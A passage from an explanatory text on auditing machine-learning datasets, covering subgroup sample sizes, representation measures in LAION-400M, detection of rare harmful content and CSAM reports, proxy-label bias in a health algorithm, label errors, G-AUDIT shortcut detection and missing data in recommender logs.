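For 30 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The lower end of the range would be below zero, which shows how rough the approximation is at this sample size. An exact calculation for 3 errors among 30 people gives a range of about 2% to 27%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 385 people.

A model can fail badly on a small cell even when its overall accuracy is high. *CIFA* (2026) tested a model on UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, and found an accuracy of 92.3% overall but only 65.9% for the worst combined subgroup. However, searching many small cells produces false alarms, so the auditor should retest a suspicious cell with new examples before reporting a failure.

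Inferred labels can also make an almost empty cell look well populated. Suppose a group makes up 100 of 10,000 people, and the classifier again has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It labels 585 people as members, 495 of them wrongly. Even if the group had no members, the classifier would label about 500 people as members, far above a minimum of 30, so someone has to check a sample from each small cell by hand.

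## Measuring how groups are portrayed and finding harmful content

A dataset can include equal numbers of women and men and still demean one group. Suppose the engineering company collects 500 CVs from women and 500 from men, each with a recruiter's comment. The recruiters wrote "pleasant" on 60 of the women's CVs but on only 20 of the men's. Counting the applicants would not reveal this, so the auditor also has to measure which words and topics appear with each group. Separately, the auditor searches for content that is harmful whoever it concerns, such as hate speech and illegal images.

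### Relative change and pointwise mutual information

Relative change compares a group's share of the items that contain a word with its share of the whole dataset:

relative change = (share among items with the word / overall share) − 1

"Pleasant" appears on 80 CVs, and women sent 60 of them (75%). Women sent 50% of all the CVs, so the relative change is 0.75 / 0.50 − 1, or +50%. A value of zero would mean no association.

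Taylor and colleagues audited the beauty filter with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a group *i* and a word or topic *t*, the formula is:

PMI = log [*P*(*i*,*t*) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*t*))]

For "pleasant", the ratio is 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.08), or 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41.

Both measures carry the same information. Dividing *P*(*i*,*t*) by *P*(*t*) gives the group's share among items with the word, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 plus the relative change:

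PMI = log (1 + relative change)

A relative change of +206% is therefore a ratio of 3.06 and a PMI of about 1.12 in natural logs.

Relative change is easier to explain than PMI, but it can make underrepresentation look milder than it is. Doubling a group's share gives +100% and halving it gives only −50%, while the PMI values are +0.69 and −0.69. Groups of very different sizes are hard to compare with either measure. The share of a group that makes up half of a dataset can rise by at most 100%, while the share of a group that makes up 2% could rise by 4,900%.

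Rare words produce unreliable results. If a word appears in ten captions and a group makes up 5% of the dataset, a single image of that group among the ten produces a relative change of +100%. When Girrbach and colleagues measured the gender associations of individual words, they used only words that appeared at least 100 times.

### Crime words, sentiment and topics in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender and race of people in LAION-400M, then tested whether some groups appeared with crime-related captions more often than others. They compiled 63 words, including "thief", "bribery", "ransomware" and "acquittal", and retrieved every image whose caption contained at least one. They discarded images with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its overall share.

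| Group | Relative change | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |

These figures do not show whether the captions describe the people pictured as criminals. The person pictured beside the word "corruption" might be a judge, a reporter or a victim. Girrbach and colleagues removed words that do not clearly refer to crime, such as "insane", but they kept "battery", which in a caption may well refer to the electrical kind. An auditor would have to read a random sample of captions for each group to estimate how many describe the person shown as a criminal.

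They also measured the tone of the captions with VADER, a program that rates text using rules and a list of positive and negative words. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Captions for Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share, 40%, and the lowest average score, 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people.

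Women seem to fare well by this measure, but a hate-speech detector flagged more hateful, targeted and aggressive captions for images of women than for images of men. Much of what it rated most hateful was sexual content. Both results can be true, because a caption that sexualizes a woman may consist largely of flattering words. The detector was also designed mainly to recognize hate against women and immigrants, so it may miss abuse of men.

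Word lists find only what the auditor thought to look for. To find other themes, Girrbach and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break complicated patterns down into a few simpler ones:

1. One AI model wrote a description of each of the roughly 200 million people, and another converted each description into a list of numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder learned to rebuild each list from a large stock of features, using only 20 or 32 of them at a time. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to represent a recurring theme.
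3. The researchers matched each feature to the five closest of 2,392 topics, such as "basketball" or "beauty pageants".
4. They counted how often each feature was active in descriptions of 14 groups (two genders in each of seven racial or ethnic categories) and calculated the PMI between groups and topics. They averaged the results over 24 autoencoders.

The topics most associated with Black men included basketball and assault, and those for Black women included poverty and hunger. Middle Eastern men were associated with Islam, firearms and military service. The topics for White people were more general, such as aging, pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that White people are the default in LAION-400M.

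Some of the matches are mistakes. "Java (programming language)" ranked high for Southeast Asian people because of the Indonesian island, and "curling" came second for Black women, probably because descriptions mentioned curly hair. More seriously, an AI model wrote the descriptions, so a stereotype could come from that model instead of the photographs. Girrbach and colleagues found few crime words and a mostly positive tone in the descriptions, which is some reassurance about crime but little about topics like sport or poverty.

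### Associations that come from the news or the world

Girrbach and colleagues accept that some associations may reflect existing conditions. Other associations result partly from their method. They trained their race classifier on images whose captions named particular countries, so the association between South Asian men and cricket is not surprising.

News coverage alone could produce a large gap. Suppose crime words appear in 5% of news captions and 0.1% of other captions, regardless of who is pictured. If 60% of one group's images come from news sites, compared with 20% of everyone else's, crime words will appear in the captions of 3.04% of that group's images and 1.08% of the rest. The group's rate is 2.8 times as high even though no caption writer treated its members differently. LAION-400M records the web address of each image, so an auditor can test this explanation by calculating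 the relative change separately for news sites and other sites. If the association disappears within each type of site, the mix of sites explains it.

An association can do harm even when it has an innocent explanation. An image search for "terrorist" that returns mostly Middle Eastern men demeans people who have nothing to do with terrorism, even if every photograph is a genuine news picture. Editors also choose which events to cover, so accurate captions can together misrepresent a region. Girrbach and colleagues object that the topics they found portray the Middle East as a place of armed conflict and Southeast Asia as underdeveloped.

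Whether the auditor should report a pattern as a fault depends on the dataset's intended use. People searching an archive of war reporting need pictures of armed men in the places where wars happened. The same pattern would be a fault in training data for a program that draws "a man from Jordan" on request, because the program could learn to draw him armed.

### Finding harmful content when it is rare

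An auditor can look for harmful content by reading a random sample. Human readers can take context into account, and the results apply to the whole dataset. However, a sample can easily miss rare content. If 0.1% of items are harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If an auditor finds none in 3,000 items, the rate is probably below 0.1%, but a dataset of 400 million items could still contain up to 400,000 harmful ones.

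A classifier can check every item, but when harmful content is rare, most of what it flags will be harmless. Suppose that 0.1% of 400 million items are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360,000 | 3,996,000 | 4,356,000 |
| Not flagged | 40,000 | 395,604,000 | 395,644,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 399,600,000 | 400,000,000 |

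The classifier flags about 4.4 million items, of which only 8% are harmful. An auditor who reported the flagged share, 1.09%, as the rate of harmful content would overstate that rate elevenfold. Correcting for classifier error is risky because overestimating the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point would reduce the corrected rate to zero.

Having people check a random sample of the flagged items is safer. In a sample of 1,000, about 83 would be harmful, which implies roughly 290,000 to 440,000 harmful items among all those flagged. The 40,000 that the classifier missed are much harder to estimate, since they make up only one in 9,900 unflagged items. The auditor should therefore present the result as a minimum.

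Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, screened 7.94 million AI-generated images intended for training. One safety classifier flagged 1.2% of them, but 14.7% were flagged by at least one of four classifiers. A reported rate means little unless the auditor names the classifier and describes what it flags as unsafe.

To find illegal images, auditors can use child-protection organizations' databases of hashes, which are short codes computed from known images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches similar versions of a picture. The auditor compares codes without opening the images. This method can find a handful of images among billions, but only if someone has already reported them.

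### Audits of Tiny Images and LAION, 2020–2023

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large datasets*, exposed harmful content in the image dataset 80 Million Tiny Images by examining its category names. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, the dataset's makers, from MIT and New York University, copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, the dictionary database that also supplied ImageNet's labels, and automatically downloaded images for each one. Some of the nouns were slurs. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were filed under one racial slur and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

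The makers apologized and withdrew the collection, which dated from 2006. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automated use of WordNet and added that the images, at only 32 by 32 pixels, could be hard for people to recognize. The image size explains why nobody could reliably check the pictures, but the labels also went unchecked, and a program could have searched the 53,000 nouns for known slurs in seconds. ImageNet's makers had reviewed their own labels and, as Prabhu and Birhane report, concluded that only 158 of 2,832 categories for people should remain.

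In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M soon after its release. They began with its online search tool, where ordinary words such as "Indian", "aunty" and "big" returned pornographic images. The search tool might have caused these results, so they also searched the captions directly. For three words, they counted how many matching items had a term such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult" in the caption or web address. They then checked how LAION's filter had rated those items.

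| Word in caption | Items | Items with a listed term | Of these, rated "unlikely" to be unsafe by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 (38%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 1,623 (59%) |

LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset was unsafe and described its filter as conservative, meaning more likely to flag too much than too little. The table is weaker evidence against both claims than it first appears, because "hot" and "adult" also occur in innocent captions, such as one for a nun costume in adult sizes. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that proper filtering needs more sophisticated methods than matching words. The percentages also lack a baseline, so an auditor would need the same figure for all captions to calculate a relative change for "Latina".

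Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a later collection of about two billion English pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. A classifier gave each caption scores from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and they counted captions with any score above 0.5:

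hate content rate = 100 × captions above the threshold / captions sampled

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). The study's headline increase of about 12% is deliberately cautious, because it compares the lower bound for LAION-2B-en with the upper bound for LAION-400M. The central estimates differ by 15%.

Birhane and colleagues also found that 0.24% of captions were probably hateful among pairs whose images LAION's image filter rated safe. Some of the most toxic captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. The researchers therefore recommend filtering images and text together.

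The comparison between the two datasets is more informative than either rate alone. At rates this low, a classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless captions could produce almost the entire count. What counts as hateful is also partly a matter of judgment. For example, one caption that scored 0.90 for hate was a political complaint about spending on illegal immigrants. If the classifier makes the same mistakes on both datasets, the difference between them is real. But as noted earlier, LAION filtered the two collections differently, so the difference may not be due to size.

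### The Stanford report on LAION-5B

In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links that includes LAION-2B-en. Another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel combined PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a search for images similar to those already found (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). The last two could find images not yet in any database.

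Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children without viewing the images, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where possible. According to 404 Media, the researchers found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them. The validated images amount to about one in every 5.8 million links, so a random sample of a million links would probably have contained none.

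LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contain only links, that it had filtered them for illegal content before release, and that it was taking them down temporarily for a safety check. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had already discussed the possibility that such material was in their data. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the report from journalists only a day before publication, too late to act first.

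For its own check, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this count an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands.

But LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images whose exact hashes it had. The Canadian hashes matched 1,129 links, the British ones 18 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap. The first two lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's hashes. Since two large databases lacked hashes for that many links, all three may lack hashes for others. Exact hashes also do not match altered copies.

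LAION accepted that current filters are not reliable enough by themselves. Like the Stanford team, it recommends that dataset makers check their data against hashes of known images. Thiel scanned only LAION's data, so his results do not show how common such images are in other collections.

### What newer audits have found

Makers of new image collections now combine several of these methods. Aubin and colleagues gathered 121.1 million images for MONET, then dropped 1.29 million that were missing from the safer version of LAION's data. They removed another 1.19 million that at least one of several classifiers had flagged, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harmful images. Finally, they inspected by eye the 100 images most similar to a small set of unsafe ones and found nothing else harmful. This check could only reveal content that resembled the unsafe images they started with, and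 they say that no filter can guarantee full coverage.

Some recent audits have looked for private information. Girrbach and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found sensitive personal data in CommonPool. In 2024, Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children. LAION confirmed this for only some of the pictures but removed all the matching links.

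Rates of harmful content in text depend heavily on what auditors count. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of Common Crawl, the web archive behind both LAION and C4, which found that 4.02% to 5.24% of the text it examined was hate speech. The figure was 17.78% when text counted as hate speech if it contained a single phrase from a list of hateful expressions. Neither figure can be compared with the 0.3% for LAION's captions, because a web page has far more room than a caption for an offensive phrase.

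An average can also hide large differences between languages. Birhane and colleagues describe an audit of CCAligned, a collection of matched texts in 119 languages. For 11 languages, more than 10% of the content was pornographic, and for English paired with Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, the share was 24%. Speakers of such languages often have little other data, so an auditor should report harmful content for each language separately.

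Auditors are also beginning to test the tools that produce these rates. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents software with 14 checks for text datasets and the programs that score them. Some checks test for stereotypes in the data, and others examine how a scoring program behaves on the audited texts.

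## Checking labels and finding shortcuts

A dataset can have the right number of people from each group and portray them all fairly, but still produce a bad model because its labels are wrong. Even with correct labels, a model can be bad if it learns to predict them from something irrelevant, such as the rulers that some clinics place beside suspicious moles in photographs. The auditor should check the labels before looking for such shortcuts, because that search assumes the labels are correct.

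### The health algorithm that predicted cost

An auditor can check a proxy label by finding a better measure of what the label is supposed to represent, then testing whether the two are related in the same way in every group. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

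The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Cost is a convenient label because insurers already record it and sicker patients usually cost more. The researchers audited it in four steps:

1. They identified 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, using the race that patients had reported.
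2. They obtained the program's risk score for each patient in each year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra care, and doctors considered those above the 55th.
3. They linked the scores to medical records, which listed chronic conditions, laboratory results and blood pressure.
4. They compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

If the score measured need equally well for both groups, this equation would hold:

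average illness at a given score, Black patients = average illness at that score, White patients

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 White patients had. But the program predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so checking it against its own label would not have exposed the problem.

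Nor would comparing average costs, which were higher for Black patients:

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost divided by conditions | about $6,300 | about $4,400 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The third row is only a rough guide, since some conditions cost more to treat than others. It fits Obermeyer and colleagues' explanation that unequal access to care means less money is spent on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient.

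NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how they then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose each one. If Black patients had less access to doctors, more of their conditions may have gone unrecorded, which would make the true gap larger. Laboratory tests and blood pressure depend less on diagnosis, and they also showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients. The audit still relied on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care.

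*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* classifies this case as both selection bias and proxy bias. Proxy bias is the more useful description because the remedy was a different label. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

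### When a better score against the label means a worse prediction

A distorted label can also mislead a team deciding which features to include. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse.

Suppose two people each have four past arrests, but police catch 40% of offenses in the first person's neighborhood and 20% in the second's. The first person probably committed about 10 offenses and the second about 20. If their offense counts then move halfway toward an average of 15, the first person will commit 12.5 offenses and the second 17.5, so we would expect 5 arrests for the first and 3.5 for the second. A model that includes the neighborhood would correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but anyone who took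 arrests as a measure of crime would wrongly conclude that this person was more likely to offend.

In the simplest version of the result, a team should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The auditor can measure the first correlation but usually has to make an assumption about the second, because nobody has recorded the true outcome.

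Medical data can contain similar clues. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted strokes. These predictors mainly identified people who used a lot of health care. An auditor who finds such predictors should check whether the label records who had a stroke or who had one diagnosed.

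### Re-annotating a sample

When no better measure exists, people can label some of the examples again. The engineering company could draw 100 CVs from women and 100 from men at random, remove signs of gender, and ask two experienced engineers to rate them without seeing the recruiters' labels. If the engineers find 50 CVs in each group suitable, but the recruiters had approved 48 of the men's and 30 of the women's, the recruiters' labels are probably unfair to women. The engineers might share the recruiters' prejudices, but hiding gender makes those prejudices harder to act on.

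The auditor should also report how often the new annotators agree, separately for each group. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, can mislead here because it depends on how common each label is. Suppose two doctors agree on 90% of the images in each of two groups:

| | Share each doctor calls malignant | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 |
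| Group B | 10% | 82% | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The doctors disagree equally often in both groups, but kappa makes group B's labels look much less reliable, so the auditor should report raw agreement too. Annotators can also agree on a mistake, as with the toxic-language labels.

### Searching a test set for label errors

Label errors in a test set can make a good model look biased. If 2% of the labels for men and 8% of the labels for women are wrong, a perfect model would score 98% for men and 92% for women.

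Relabelling a whole test set is expensive, but a model can help find the likeliest errors:

1. Divide the test set into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and use it to predict the labels of the part left out.
2. Flag every example for which the model confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one.
3. Have people recheck the flagged examples without telling them which label is the recorded one.
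4. Have them recheck a random sample of the unflagged examples too, to estimate how many errors the model missed.

Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 images, and people find that 300 of these have the wrong label. They also check 500 of the other 9,500 and find five errors, which suggests about 95 in that group. The test set then has roughly 395 errors, or 4%, whereas checking only the flagged images would have given 3%.

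This method is good at finding isolated labeling errors but poor at finding measurement bias, because a model trained on consistently unfair ratings learns to predict them. If recruiters underrated nearly all the women, the model would flag the few fair ratings of women as errors.

Label errors can also spread between datasets. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 public collections of abdominal scans and found that 59.1% of the cases were reused. An auditor who finds a mislabelled scan should therefore look for it in related collections. AI programs and experts labelled some collections together. If the experts overlooked a program's mistakes, a model that makes the same mistakes will score well.

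### Utility and detectability

A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in the dataset but is not a sound basis for the task. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a dataset of skin images from a clinic for high-risk patients and a general practice with far fewer cancers. The two used different cameras, and one regularly photographed lesions beside a ruler. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, then fail on smartphone pictures. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a system that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with cancer and produced 40% more false positives when markings were present.

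*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding likely shortcuts before anyone trains a model for the task. G-AUDIT extends an earlier method for images, from *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), to text and tables. ICT Health reports that *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the newer study.

An attribute is a risk only if it reveals something about the label and a model can detect it in the input. G-AUDIT measures these two properties, called utility and detectability, in four steps:

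1. List the recorded attributes, including the clinic, camera and year as well as the patient's age, sex and race.
2. Calculate each attribute's utility from the attributes and labels alone.
3. Train models to predict each attribute from the input, using cross-validation: split the data into parts, hold out each part in turn and train on the rest. Every example then gets a prediction from a model that never trained on it, and detectability measures how well the predictions match the true values.
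4. Rank the attributes and ask experts to examine those that score high on both measures.

Utility is the mutual information between an attribute *A* and a label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty about it in bits. H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the attribute is known. If a share *p* of the images is malignant, then:

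H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose a dataset has 500 malignant and 500 benign images, so the entropy of the label is 1 bit. A ruler appears in 400 of the malignant images and 100 of the benign ones, so 80% of images with a ruler are malignant, compared with 20% of those without one. The entropy of the label is 0.72 bits in both groups, so knowing whether an image contains a ruler provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the label.

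Now suppose 260 of the malignant images and 240 of the benign ones show women. The patient's sex then gives only about 0.001 bits of information about the label. Chance could explain this, since an unrelated attribute with two values would average about 0.0007 bits in a sample of 1,000. An unrelated attribute with 20 values, such as a list of hospitals, would average about 0.014 bits. Drenkow and colleagues therefore adjust for chance and rescale the result so that 1 means the attribute matches the label perfectly.

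### When to condition on the label

Detectability is harder to measure because a model can sometimes predict an attribute without detecting it. In the ruler example, a model that identified cancer perfectly but could not detect rulers could predict "ruler" for every malignant image and "no ruler" for every benign one. Its ruler predictions would be right 80% of the time.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact". They left the images unchanged but recorded a nonexistent mark more often for malignant lesions than for benign ones. When the association was strong enough, models predicted the recorded mark much better than chance. This advantage disappeared when the researchers conditioned on the label, meaning they compared predictions with the recorded marks separately for malignant and benign images.

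Conditioning on the label is appropriate when the label causes the input, as when cancer changes how skin looks. G-AUDIT then trains separate models for malignant and benign images. The auditor should also compare predicted and true attributes within each diagnosis, because if one model always predicted "ruler" and the other always predicted "no ruler", their combined predictions would again be right 80% of the time.

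When the input causes the label, conditioning on the label can make unrelated variables appear related. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of disease and trauma wounds, which can both cause death. Suppose that in a group of 100 patients, 20 have a disease and 20 have wounds, four of them have both, and everyone with either one dies. In the whole group, 20% of the patients with wounds have the disease, as do 20% of those without. But among the 36 who die, all 16 without wounds have the disease, compared with four of the 20 with wounds. A variable with two separate causes, like death in this example, is called a collider. A model trained only on patients who died could use disease to predict wounds, although the two are unrelated in the whole group. If the direction of cause is unclear, the auditor can measure detectability with and without conditioning.

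### Results for skin images, health records and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, using malignant or benign as the label. They left out images missing any attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
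| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size were the clearest risks, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The models could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin color would have missed both risks.

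The earlier study examined HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin images from two sites. It ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin color, rulers and ink markings. It could test for rulers because other researchers had recorded which images contained them. The ISIC 2019 audit did not include rulers among its attributes, so it did not measure whether they were a concern.

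The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatizing language. For example, "claims" may express doubt in "the patient claims" but not in "insurance claims." In passages about patients' compliance and about their appearance or demeanor, the clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

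The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive care patients, with death as the label. Some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. For example, the data used a negative number to mark a missing temperature, which a model could easily recognize. Hospitals may follow different rules for ordering tests, so a missing result may reveal more about the hospital than about the patient. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it may be a legitimate sign of severe illness.

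### Calibration with a synthetic marker

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a shortcut of a given strength could do. They used AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calibration works as follows:

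1. Add an obvious synthetic marker to the data, such as a watermark on an image or an extra column in a table, and make it match the label.
2. Reverse the marker for some examples until it has the desired utility.
3. Train a model for the original task on these data.
4. Test the model on images in which the marker has the same relationship with the label as in training.
5. Test it again with the marker fully reversed, so that every benign image has it and no malignant image does, and calculate the fall in AUC.

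For the skin images, a marker with about the same utility as the riskiest real attributes lowered the AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case. If the AUC started at 0.90, the chance of ranking a malignant lesion below a benign one would triple from 10% to 30%. Some attributes in the intensive care data could also lower the AUC by up to 0.2. The association between a marker and the label need not be strong. In a balanced dataset, a marker with a utility of 0.05 matches the label only about 63% of the time.

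Real harm is likely to be smaller, because few clinics would completely reverse a pattern and most attributes are harder to detect than a watermark. But the calibration tests one marker at a time, and a model could combine several weak shortcuts. An ordinary test set from the same clinics as the training data would not reveal the harm, because the shortcut would still work there. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises checking test sets for unexpected associations, such as one between patients' age and scanner type.

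### What a low or high score means

An attribute with low utility can still identify a group for which the model works badly. Suppose a dataset has 950 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and half the images in each group show malignant lesions. Skin color then has zero utility, but a model has only 25 malignant examples on dark skin to learn from. G-AUDIT's result for skin color in ISIC 2019 therefore does not show that a model would work equally well on all skin colors.

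Testing attributes one at a time can also miss combinations that predict the label. If one clinic photographs mostly malignant lesions on women and mostly benign ones on men, and another does the opposite, clinic and sex together predict the label well, even though neither may predict it alone.

Requiring several detection methods to agree reduces false alarms, but it can miss weak shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 methods on artificial data. Three of them reported shortcuts where none existed, and requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these false alarms. But only five methods detected the weakest real shortcut, so the same rule would have missed it.

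A high score on both measures does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut either. Age predicts skin cancer partly because the risk changes with age, and Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their ranking because they are clinically relevant. Someone who knows the disease and how the clinics work has to decide whether a model may use an attribute. The answer can depend on where the model will run. A ruler in a clinic's photo may reflect a dermatologist's well-founded suspicion, but no dermatologist is involved when someone photographs a mole at home.

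## How recommender data are produced and what they leave out

A recommender picks films, songs, products or videos for each user, and much of its data exists only because an earlier version of the system showed someone an item. An interaction log records what users clicked, rated, bought or played. An auditor can count the users in a log and check its entries, but cannot learn from this why most possible entries are missing or how they would differ from the recorded ones.

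### A table that is mostly empty

Researchers usually treat a log as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and the user's reaction in each cell. Most cells are empty. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with 6,040 users and 3,706 films, where 1,000,209 ratings fill 4.47% of the table. In the paper's sample of Yelp restaurant ratings, only 0.26% of the cells are filled.

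Ratings are explicit feedback, while clicks, plays and viewing times are implicit feedback, from which the system has to infer what people like. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, note that ratings cost more to collect but carry more information. A one-star rating clearly expresses dislike, whereas a missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item.

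The meaning of implicit feedback also depends on how the screen presents items. On one screen of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, users tap a thumbnail to watch, so a click shows interest. On another, videos start automatically, so viewing time is the more useful signal (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*).

### From exposure to a recorded reaction

A system has to show someone a film, a step called exposure, before its log can contain that person's rating of it. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Raja and Vats (2025) simulated a system that showed five items to each of 1,000 users and strongly favored some of its 200 items. By their formula, the most favored item would appear about 125 times and the least favored less than once. If the system never shows an item, the item gets no clicks, even if people would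 have liked it.

The user also has to notice the item, which depends on its position in the list. Suppose 80% of users look at the first item and 20% look at the tenth. If a quarter of those who look at either item click on it, the click rates are 20% and 5%. Judged by these rates, the first item seems four times as appealing as the tenth, even though users who look at either one are equally likely to click on it.

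Self-selection then shapes the data, because people mostly watch films they expect to like and then choose whether to rate them. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service about how often they rated songs. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about. Ratings can also reflect rewards for leaving a review, or conformity to other people's ratings.

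These steps multiply:

chance of a recorded rating = chance of being shown × chance of being noticed × chance of being chosen × chance of being rated

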